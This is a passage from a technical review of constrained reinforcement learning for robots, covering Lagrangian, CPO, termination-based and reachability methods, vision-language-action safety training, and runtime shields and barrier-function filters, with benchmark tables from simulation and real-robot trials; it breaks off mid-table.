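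Here $\Delta$ is the current excess of cost over the limit, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three constants $K$. The $\Delta$ term penalizes cost strongly while it is above the limit and drops to zero as soon as it returns to the limit. The $\partial$ term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

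The experiments ran in Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals on an open floor with randomly placed hazards. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and touching a hazard adds cost. The robots range from a moving point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. On one Doggo task, the ordinary method made the cost swing above and below every limit tested, from 50 to 200 per run. Adding the proportional term damped the swings and kept reward high.

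Making the ordinary multiplier move faster also removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Across four tasks, with four training runs per setting, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost over a wide range of multiplier speeds. These results are good evidence for the diagnosis, but they all come from simulation, and a limit of 50 hazard costs per run is far too loose for a robot among people.

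### Limiting each step of training

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), the algorithm that gave the 2017 paper its title, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It does not carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate three things: its cost, and the directions in which small changes to the network's weights would raise the reward and raise the cost.
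2. Find the change that promises the most reward, while the predicted cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one.
3. Check the proposed change against the collected data, and shrink it if it fails.
4. If no permitted change can bring the cost within the limit, ignore the reward for this round and take a step that only lowers the cost.

The second step solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta$$

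where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of reward and cost. The second condition defines the *trust region*. The matrix $H$ converts a change in weights into a change in behaviour, and $\delta$ sets how much change one round allows. The region is necessary because the estimates come from the old policy's experience and become unreliable for a policy that acts very differently.

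Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ measures, in the worst state, how much the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\delta = 0.01$ and a modest $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If a step can cost at most 1, the largest possible discounted total is 100, so at these settings the bound allows even a policy that breaks the rule at every step and guarantees nothing about the robot. The bound does show that smaller training steps mean smaller worst-case breaches.

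The bound also assumes an exact solution, but the practical algorithm uses approximations and samples. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a safety margin, which they create by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

CPO's measured behaviour was much better than the bound. In simulated tasks with a point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, it brought the cost close to the limit and mostly kept it there. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of training step usually met the limit eventually but strayed from it during training. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method kept the cost near the limit until about round 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust.

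### Cutting off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid multipliers altogether. The name stands for Constraints as Terminations. Many training set-ups already end an attempt when the robot falls, which costs it all the reward it could still have earned. CaT extends this to any breach and makes the loss depend on the size of the breach:

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

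Here $\delta$ is the probability that future reward ends at this step, and is unrelated to the $\delta$ in CPO. The term $c_i^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot violates constraint $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest probability that constraint $i$ can produce.

Suppose a joint may apply up to 3 newton-metres of torque, recent breaches have reached 1 newton-metre above that, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. A joint that exceeds the limit by 0.4 newton-metres gives $\delta = 0.1$. The algorithm then multiplies the reward from this step onwards by 0.9 but doesn't end the attempt, so the simulated robot can learn how to get back within the limit. Ten such steps in a row would leave about 35% of the later reward. As the robot improves and its largest breaches shrink, a breach of 0.4 newton-metres produces a higher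 $\delta$, which maintains the incentive to stay within the limit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for constraints that the robot should never break, such as keeping its body off the ground, and raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the others. The method needs rewards that are zero or positive. A robot that expected negative future rewards would gain by cutting them off, so it could learn to break constraints on purpose, much as the drone in Schmid and colleagues' example crashed to save its battery.

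A drawback of CaT's simplicity is that the designer can specify the torque limit but not how often the robot may exceed it. That frequency results from training, so the designer can only measure it afterwards and adjust $p_i^{\max}$. In this respect CaT resembles a fixed penalty.

### What the methods did on legged robots

Legged robots are a natural test of constrained training because they must meet many limits at once. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies with three rewards and 11 constraints. Earlier projects often used ten or more rewards. Six of the constraints limited how often something undesirable happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range. The other five limited averages, such as the average speed at which the feet slipped.

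One training method adds a term $\log(d - J_C)/t$ to the objective for each constraint, where $J_C$ is the policy's cost and $d$ is the limit on that cost. The term falls steeply as the cost nears the limit and hardly changes when the cost is far below it. The constant $t$ sets how close to the limit the steep part begins. A new policy usually violates several limits, so the algorithm loosens those at first and tightens them as the policy improves.

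They trained seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Between robots, they retuned only one of the three reward weights, the one for torque. They then ran policies on two real four-legged robots, without further training, over slopes, stairs, leaves and loose planks. They recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data from one of these robots, Raibo. On average, 0.7% of joint positions, 0.1% of joint speeds and 0.2% of torques were outside their ranges, below the limit of 2.5% for each.

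That clearly passes, but it still means about ten seconds per joint outside the position range. This is acceptable when the range describes a preferred way of walking, but less acceptable when leaving it can break a motor.

A year later, Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres. In simulation on flat ground, CaT policies exceeded the limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a version of P3O, an earlier penalty method, and earned more reward. When every constraint had $p_i^{\max} = 1$, the robot learned nothing. They thought strict enforcement had hindered exploration.

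The real robot then attempted each of four obstacles 40 times, with the attempts spread over four separately trained policies. One version of CaT rewarded following the commanded speed, while the other made it a constraint too.

| Obstacle | Speed as reward: success | Torque over limit | Speed as constraint: success | Torque over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% of time | 97.5% | 0.5% of time |
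| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| High platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

The version that succeeded more often overall also exceeded the torque limit more on every obstacle. On the sideways stairs, the more cautious version often did not climb. The fast and slow policies showed the same trade-off, and the method did not require anyone to choose a balance in advance. External cameras tracked the robot's position and supplied the shape of the ground, so the robot did not have to sense the obstacles itself.

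Both studies are old for such a fast-moving field, but later work builds on them. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed the reward, defining the task entirely through constraints. Sony's Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic wheeled legs, had to stand up from a random pose. It had to reach the final pose and finish level without falling, touching the floor with its body or swinging a leg joint faster than 2 radians per second. A Lagrangian method set the weight of each constraint.

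In simulation, Ishihara and colleagues found that policies trained on five hand-designed rewards all failed to reach the upright pose, while a policy trained on only the pose and falling constraints succeeded. They do not claim that every reward would fail. On the real robot, the policy with all five kinds of constraint stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, including nine especially awkward ones.

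In the simulation, adding one constraint also worsened a quantity that had no limit. With constraints on pose and falling only, the fastest joint movement averaged 3.0 radians per second. Adding the constraint on body contact raised it to 8.9. The robot's body touched the floor less, evidently because the policy swung the legs harder. Adding a limit on joint speed reduced the average to 1.1. With all five constraints it was 1.7, and the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero.

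The multipliers in this experiment were roughly a record of which constraints the policy had trouble meeting, and for how long. The multiplier for falling levelled off early, because the robot soon learned not to fall, while those for pose, body contact and leg speed kept climbing. They could not measure how much reward the policy gave up to meet each constraint, because there was no reward to give up. They could still help an engineer see which limit is causing difficulty.

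### Are physical units easier to work with?

A common argument for constraints is that an engineer can interpret a limit on average foot slip of 0.1 metres per second, but not a slip penalty of 1,000. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated task. They started with a robot that moved forward but bumped its body, slipped and used the wrong gait, then fixed the three faults one at a time.

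Training with rewards alone took nine runs. The weight on body contact rose from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before the bumping stopped. The weight on slipping rose in the same steps, but at 10,000 the robot walked noticeably worse, so the weight was reduced to 1,000. Two more runs fixed the gait but made the slipping slightly worse. Training with constraints took three runs, one for each fault, and the final robot was slightly better on speed, slip and gait than the one trained with rewards alone.

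This comparison covers one scenario on a toy task, and the designers of the winning method ran both sides. Someone with more experience of reward weights might not have started at 1. Their test of transfer between robots is more convincing. They applied settings tuned for Raibo to Anymal C, a robot that weighs twice as much and has differently shaped legs. The only reward weight that changed was the one for torque, which was adjusted automatically for the robot's mass. The constrained version followed speed commands about as well as before, while the reward-only version did much worse and moved its joints far from their normal positions. Kim and colleagues explain that the sizes of the reward terms change with a robot's build, so the old weights no longer balance them in the same way. The limits, which set the walking style in the constrained version, carried over better.

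Ramirez and colleagues found a similar saving outside robotics. They needed seven training runs to find a penalty that made half of a neural network's weights zero, and they cite earlier work that reached this target in one run with a constraint. Their argument about accountability seems more important for safety than the saved time. An engineer who raises a speed limit from 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second has visibly relaxed a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight may have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

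But expressing a limit in physical units does not determine its value. Kim and colleagues set their limits on slipping and unwanted body movement from training logs, and chose hip ranges for the two-legged robot after watching videos of it online. Their method also has constants with no physical meaning, such as $t$. When they raised $t$ from 100 to 1,000, unwanted body movement averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. At $t = 10$, the robot stayed far inside its limits but did its task less well. They were, however, able to use the same setting for all seven robots. The evidence therefore supports the claim that limits are easier to state, check and carry over to another robot, but the claim that they are easier to tune rests mostly on demonstrations by people who favour constraints.

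### What the benchmarks show

Comparisons between algorithms conflict a good deal. In a 2017 comparison, CPO kept to limits better than a Lagrangian method. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in 2019 and, according to Stooke and colleagues, found that simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO. Stooke and colleagues then improved on those methods with PID control, but *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant gain from PID control, even after a lot of tuning. Its own method gives the policy the remaining safety budget as an extra input. The table gives results for a simulated car driving to goals among hazards. These results come from training, so they include some of the car's early mistakes.

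| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Cost that 10% of runs exceed | Cost that 1% of runs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with PID | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control had the lowest mean cost of the three methods that limit average cost but the worst result in the last column, so comparing only the means would rank it above the other two. The methods that directly address bad runs did far better on those runs but earned 5% to 8% less reward.

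The ranking of methods changes again in the 2025 results from Ishihara and colleagues. On the standing-up task, averaged over five training runs, their own Lagrangian algorithm learned fastest, and an older one based on soft actor-critic reached a similar level more slowly. CaT, which had done well on Solo-12, failed to learn the task, as did a Lagrangian version of PPO, one of the most common algorithms in robot learning. Both also failed on a simple pendulum when the constraint applied only at the final moment, plausibly because they cope badly with such late feedback. A good result on walking is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on other tasks.

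Except in the 2019 comparison, the researchers who ran each comparison found that their own method performed best. This is normal in machine learning, and it is a reason to discount small differences. CPO nevertheless remains a reference point. *CSPO* (2026) describes it in detail as a related algorithm, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a variant of it. For a robot, the more useful lesson from the benchmarks is probably to check the worst runs as well as the mean, and to test several algorithms on the actual task.

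### From the simulator to the real robot

All these methods let the robot break its limits while it learns. In the two-policy example, the first three rounds exceeded the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that some convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes a long series of breaches likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter, and says that physical systems often still need safeguards during training and use.

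These breaches do no harm in a simulator, so Kim and colleagues set the problem aside. The problem returns if the robot keeps learning after deployment, as the race car in As and colleagues' study did.

When a policy is trained in simulation, the expected cost in the CMDP is an average over simulated missions, which may not match the cost on the real robot. Kim and colleagues' recordings show that it can carry over well. In simulation, Raibo's joints were outside their position range 1.5% of the time and exceeded their torque limits 0.1% of the time. Outdoors, on different ground, the figures were 0.7% and 0.2%. Both remained well within the limit because the policy had kept a wide margin. CPO tends to produce policies that sit exactly at their limit, and such a policy would have exceeded it if its violations had doubled as the torque violations did here.

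They could check only three of their 11 constraints this way, because the robot's sensors do not directly measure the others, which include foot slip and contact between the body and the ground. The constraints on Raibo, Solo-12 and Tachyon 3 protect the machine or shape its movements, and none involves the distance to a person. They depend mostly on the robot's own body and the ground, which simulators reproduce fairly well. The delivery robot's cost depends on people, who are much harder to simulate. If real pedestrians step out more often than simulated ones, its true average cost could be well above 2, and the operator would find out only by recording near misses in the real corridor.

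## Constrained training for robots that act on images and instructions

The walking robots in the previous section received joint angles and speeds as input, and many of their limits applied to those quantities. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. One model can attempt many tasks because the task is part of its input.

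A model called SPOC controls a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. At each step it receives an instruction such as "find a bed" and two colour images, one from a camera facing the direction of travel and one from a camera facing the arm. It uses these and its last 100 steps to pick one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, or picking up an object. OpenVLA-OFT, a model for robot arms, produces seven numbers per step, six to move and turn the gripper and one to open or close it.

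Safety costs are harder to define for such models. The delivery robot's cost came from comparing a laser reading with half a metre, but SPOC's two images contain about half a million colour values, none of which is a distance. The instruction also affects what counts as a breach. Touching a mug is a breach if the task is to pick up the plate beside it, but not if the task is to pick up the mug. Some breaches depend on things that are no longer in view, such as a chair the robot has just turned away from.

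In simulation, designers can compute the cost from the simulator's exact record of every object and contact, while the policy receives only images. The policy then has to learn which images tend to come before a cost.

### Five hazards in simulated homes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained SPOC further in this way. They used 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 3D objects, because a policy can only learn to avoid mistakes that the training scenes give it a chance to make. They concentrated on five hazards, each with a program that detects it:

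- **Corners.** The robot collides with something in a spot with little free floor around it.
- **Blind spots.** It hits an object that appeared in an earlier image but not in the current one.
- **Fragile collections.** It disturbs items in a dense group of movable objects.
- **Critical points.** It makes an unstable object, such as a knife on the edge of a table, shift or fall. The program finds unstable objects by giving everything a tiny push, noting what moves, and putting it all back.
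- **Dangerous equipment.** It touches something on a forbidden list, such as a handsaw.

Each breach adds 1 to the cost. If a breach unfolds over several steps, the whole cost is assigned to the last step. Training uses the Lagrangian method, with a single multiplier for the sum of all five costs. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that trains for task success alone. This comes to 2.3 breaches per mission for finding an object. For fetching one, a fifth of FLaRe's test cost would be nearly 9. A limit chosen this way is relative to an unsafe policy and does not reflect how many broken objects a household would accept.

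The policies were tested in simulated homes that were not used in training. The table also includes a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for breaches.

| Task | FLaRe: success | Breaches per mission | Fixed penalty: success | Breaches per mission | SafeVLA: success | Breaches per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 75.0% | 4.8 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 7.1 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
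| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 43.4 | 45.0% | 18.2 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

SafeVLA had 84% fewer breaches than FLaRe across the three tasks combined, and its success rate was slightly higher. It also had fewer breaches in scenes where the task was made impossible so that every policy would fail. There, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 breaches and FLaRe 71.7, largely because FLaRe's policy kept bumping into things.

Zhang and colleagues report improvement on all five hazards, which is true compared with the original SPOC model. Compared with FLaRe, however, contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 4 to 13 per 200 missions. These numbers are small, so the increase may be chance. But a single limit on the sum allows such an increase, because bumping into a wall counts as much as touching a lit stove, and walls are far more common.

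The training scenes seem to matter about as much as the algorithm. A policy trained with the same constrained method, but in simplified one-room homes without the special hazards, averaged 5.0 breaches when finding objects, slightly more than with the fixed penalty, and succeeded only 64.5% of the time. The experiment changed both the size of the homes and the hazards in them, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

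All these numbers come from simulation. In the real-robot test, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the pick-up task on a two-armed machine and published videos but no success or collision rates. Separate software first converted the camera images into estimated object positions, so the demonstration provides little evidence of whether the policy can recognise hazards in real images. *VLSA* (2025) objects more generally that nothing enforces the limits once such a policy is running, and proposes a runtime filter.

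### Practising inside a video model

Writing a detection program for every hazard takes work, and a simulator with exact contact records may not look much like the real workplace. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator during policy training with a *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras would show next if the robot took certain actions. Each round of training works as follows:

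1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy generates 16 attempts. For every eight actions, the world model produces eight frames of video.
2. One network scores each frame for task success. Another predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.
3. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, so a long uneventful stretch cannot dilute a dangerous moment.
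4. The algorithm compares each attempt with the other 15, and favours actions from those with above-average reward and below-average cost. A Lagrange multiplier, with a cost limit of 0.2, sets the weight of the cost.

The collision predictor still had to learn from collisions. For each group of four tasks, it and the world model were trained on 1,500 recorded simulator runs, half of which contained a collision. The method does not require collisions on real hardware or hand-written cost rules for each hazard.

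The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around an obstacle. Training covered only Level I, where the obstacle was near the target object. In Level II, the obstacle was further away, in the arm's path. "Safe success" means finishing the task without a collision. The collision-free column averages *SafeDojo*'s results for individual tasks and includes runs that failed.

| Level | Training method | Task success | Safe success | Collision-free runs |
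|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| I | SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| I | SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |
| II | Imitation only | 52.1% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| II | SafeVLA | 56.5% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| II | SafeDojo | 57.0% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

In Level I, SafeDojo leads SafeVLA by eight points on safe success, mostly because it finished more tasks. It avoided collisions barely more often (last column). In Level II, the two are even on safe success, and SafeVLA had slightly fewer runs with a collision.

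The real-robot results are stronger. Each method controlled Franka arms in ten trials of each of five tasks, with a box in the way. SafeDojo completed 70% of its 50 trials without touching the box, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 10% for imitation only. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety constraint, completed 66% of its trials but only 22% without contact. With 50 trials per method, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but one box on a table is a narrow test.

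Two details weaken the case for the constraint itself. First, the result depended heavily on the multiplier's initial value. On one simulated task, safe success was 38% with an initial value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which gave the multiplier little time to adjust, so the designers had to tune its initial value much like a fixed penalty. Second, the policy met its limit only according to the world model. On the same task, the final predicted cost was 0.10, half the permitted 0.2, yet 28% of test runs involved a collision. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not show that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

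### Correcting only near danger

The Lagrangian method weighs cost against reward in every situation, even when nothing can go wrong. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that this makes policies too cautious in some situations while still allowing constraint violations in others. They therefore include safety in training only where the robot is close to losing its last safe option.

This requires an estimate of the safe set. Suppose a margin $\ell(s)$ is positive in safe states and negative during a breach. An ordinary critic adds up future rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one. A *reachability critic* instead tracks the worst margin still to come:

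$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

Without discounting, margins of 2, 1, −0.5 and 3 along a route add up to 5.5, but their minimum is −0.5, which shows that the route is unsafe. The value is negative when even the best policy cannot avoid a breach.

During training, the critic estimates the safety of the action the policy would take in each state. If the estimate is above a threshold, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, the update ignores the reward and shifts the policy towards actions with higher safety estimates. A multiplier remains, but it affects only the states that don't pass the threshold. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no runtime filter, and the deployed robot runs the policy alone.

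The margin comes from a separate vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images. For each frame, it rates factors such as how near the closest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a danger score. A simple statistical fit then converts the score into a margin, using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened.

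In five simulated tasks, Tayal and Nambi found fewer breaches and more successful runs than with SafeVLA. They count a run as successful only if it had no breaches.

| Task | SafeVLA: success | Cost | ShieldVLA: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22% | 2.7 | 32% | 1.3 |
| Driving a small wheeled robot | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
| Finding an object in a home | 59% | 1.8 | 68% | 1.4 |
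| Fetching an object in a home | 34% | 9.0 | 49% | 5.5 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.5 |

The reduction in cost ranges from 21% to 74% and averages about 47%, somewhat less than the 57% in the paper's abstract.

A further experiment on the small wheeled robot helps separate the effect of the critic from the effect of restricting it to flagged states. With the critic used as an ordinary penalty in every state, success was 33% and cost was 7.8. Restricting it to flagged states raised success to 54% and lowered cost to 6.9. Most of the safety gain over SafeVLA therefore seems to come from the critic, and most of the gain in success from not penalizing the robot in safe states. This supports the argument about excess caution, but both findings come from a single task.

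The trade-off between reward and cost remained. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the image ratings with a plain collision signal, the wheeled robot's cost fell further, to 2.8, but its success rate dropped to 31%. The robot arm showed the same pattern.

The image ratings are also a weak point. Tayal and Nambi measured how well the ratings separated dangerous frames from safe ones shortly before contact, using AUROC, the chance that a random dangerous frame gets a worse rating than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5, and their versions scored between 0.50 and 0.61. The critic can partly make up for this because it learns from sequences and can pass a bad rating at the moment of contact back to the states that led there. But it can learn the edge of the safe set only in places the policy has visited. Tayal and Nambi describe all their safety claims as empirical and leave tests on real robots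 to future work.

### Safer results without advance warning

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, looked more closely at whether such image scores predict danger. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence, to score rendered images of simulated driving scenes. The scores are used only to guide training. The policies drive the simulated cars using lists of measurements, so they are not VLA models.

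A high CLIP score for matching descriptions of safe driving added a small bonus to the reward, and a high score for matching sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" was meant to raise the Lagrange multiplier. The baseline was the same constrained training without CLIP. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds four times the limit.

| Simulated setting | Catastrophes without CLIP | With CLIP |
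|---|---|---|
| Driving, light traffic | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Driving, medium traffic | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Driving, dense traffic | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Car reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The improvement in dense traffic is based on ten training runs per method, with a 95% interval of 3 to 22 percentage points. In light traffic the result was clearly worse, though with only three runs per method. Some of the improvement may be due to inactivity, since 29% of dense-traffic episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5% without it.

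Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether CLIP scores gave advance warning in the 1 to 40 steps before a car on a simulated race track touched something. All 96 AUROC values were below 0.5, so even the score for "about to crash" was lower on average before contact than at other times.

The danger score also had almost no influence on training, changing the multiplier by at most 0.0004 in any run. The algorithm averaged the score over 20,000 steps before updating the multiplier, so the timing of even a perfect warning would be lost.

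An engineer might use such a score as an explanation, plotting the "about to crash" score beside the car's speed and telling an operator that the car slowed down because it recognised an approaching crash. This would be true only if the score rose before the danger and the car's behaviour depended on it. On the race track, the score did not rise. The policy also never receives the image or the score, so the score could influence the car's behaviour only through training, where it had almost no effect. The improvement in dense traffic more likely came from the bonus for safe-looking scenes, or from the cars doing less.

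Tetteh and Fleming did not measure advance warning in the traffic simulator, so CLIP may have given some there. But the wording of a prompt is not evidence of what the score measures, and the same caution applies to ShieldVLA's ratings for nearness and room to manoeuvre. The experiment with the plain collision signal showed that these ratings affected training, so they can help explain how the policy came about. Using them to explain a particular stop would need a separate test of fidelity, because the deployed robot does not use them.

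### Dependence on the situations tested

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a June 2026 survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues sort safety evidence into formal proofs, statistical bounds on the probability of failure, and empirical results, which carry no guarantee beyond the situations tested. They consider the evidence to be limited for safety measures built into the policy. This evidence usually consists of totals over completed runs, such as breach counts and safe-success rates. Such totals often do not show when a hazard began or how severe it was.

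By this classification, the results for all four methods are empirical, and SafeVLA's own tests show how much they depend on the surroundings. Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials of the simulated homes but kept the layouts and hazards the same. The policy for finding objects then averaged between 2.5 and 3.2 breaches per mission, depending on the change. These averages are all above the limit of 2.3 that the policy had met in training, though still far better than FLaRe's in unchanged homes.

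SafeVLA was also tested on five types of breach that had played no part in its training, which GPT-4 had suggested after analysing recorded runs. It averaged 0.5 of these breaches per mission, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. At least 95% of the breaches of each new type also counted as breaches under the original five rules, so the result is little evidence of protection against hazards nobody had listed. None of the old or new types involves a person, and the obstacle in SafeDojo's real-robot trials was a box.

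## Checking and correcting each action before it is carried out

Constrained training reduced safety breaches by SafeVLA's policy but did not eliminate them. A safety filter is meant to catch unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. It combines a *monitor*, which estimates how safe the robot would be after the proposed action, an *intervention rule*, which uses that estimate to decide what to send to the motors, and a *fallback action*. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that most filters intervene only when the safety margin falls below a threshold. Some then replace the whole action with the fallback, while others change the proposed action only as much as necessary.

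*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) sets out when such a filter keeps a robot safe indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the fallback, used from then on, keeps the robot out of every forbidden state. The monitor may pass an action only if it leads to another recoverable state under any disturbance within a stated range. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe, because in each cycle either the proposed action passes and leads to another recoverable state, or the fallback takes over and keeps the robot out of forbidden states.

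This argument holds for any policy. A network with random weights would be just as safe behind the filter, though it would not complete its deliveries. The argument does depend on assumptions about the starting state, the range of disturbances and the model that predicts the next state. The filter's *operational design domain* is Borquez and Fisac's term for the conditions under which these assumptions hold.

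### Shields: working out the risk of every action

A shield suits a robot with a limited number of states and actions, such as one that moves between the squares of a map. An engineer supplies a model that gives the probability of each next state. Before the robot runs, software computes $P^{\min}(s)$, the lowest achievable probability of a breach from each state $s$. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action $a$ as the average of this number over the states that may come next:

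$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; P^{\min}(s')$$

Suppose the delivery robot is about to cross a wet patch beside a staircase. It gets across with probability 0.9 and slides to the top step with probability 0.1. Once across, it can avoid falling altogether, but from the top step even its safest move leads to a fall with probability 0.05. The risk of crossing is therefore $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$.

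The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. It allows the crossing at a threshold of 0.01 but blocks it at 0.001, in which case the robot must wait or take another route. On the top step, every move has a risk of at least 0.05, which exceeds both thresholds, so the shield allows only the least risky move.

The threshold applies to each action separately, and the calculation assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A policy that keeps taking permitted risks can therefore be much less safe than calculated. If a route had 100 such patches in a row, each crossing would pass the 0.01 threshold, but the robot would fall on about 39% of its trips. With a threshold of zero, the robot never falls in the model, because an action with no risk can lead only to states that offer another action with no risk.

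The engineer can also limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, in which case breaches after the last step do not count.

A shield can apply the result in two ways. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice, for instance with braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest expected reward. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, while a pre-shield needs one that can accept the list.

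Because the probabilities of people's movements are rarely known, Pranger and Könighofer's software can treat other moving agents as opponents who always make the worst possible move. The risk is then the highest that could result from any behavior the model allows those agents.

The researchers tested shields in MiniGridSafe, a set of small simulated grid worlds that they released in June 2026. In one world, the robot crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping. They compared shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against training without a shield, averaging five runs of each. With either shield, the robot earned high reward early and touched lava only a few times. Without one, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second world, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the robot. With a shield threshold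 of zero, the robot soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. Without a shield, its reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it.

These results come from training with the shield switched on, which itself affects learning. They also come from simulated worlds where the software generates the shield's model directly from the simulation, so the model is guaranteed to be correct. They show that a shield works when its model is correct, which the mathematics already implies, but they are not evidence of how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

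The method is also limited to small problems, because the software has to enumerate every state. A map of 100 by 100 squares with eight headings and five speeds gives 400,000 states for the robot alone. Adding two people who can each stand on any square gives 40 trillion. One remedy is to wait until the robot is running and analyse only the states it could reach in the next few steps. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that this analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time, so it suits only robots that can pause without causing harm.

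### Slowing down near a wall

A robot that can drive at any speed and stand at any point has infinitely many states, so no table can list them. A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

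$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed gain, the simplest of the options they allow. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from a wall, so $h$ is its distance minus 0.2 metres. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot 1.0 metre away has $h = 0.8$ and may approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. If the policy asks for 1.5 metres per second towards the wall, the filter responds as follows:

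| Distance to wall | $h$ | Speed towards the wall after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.8 | 1.5 m/s (unchanged) |
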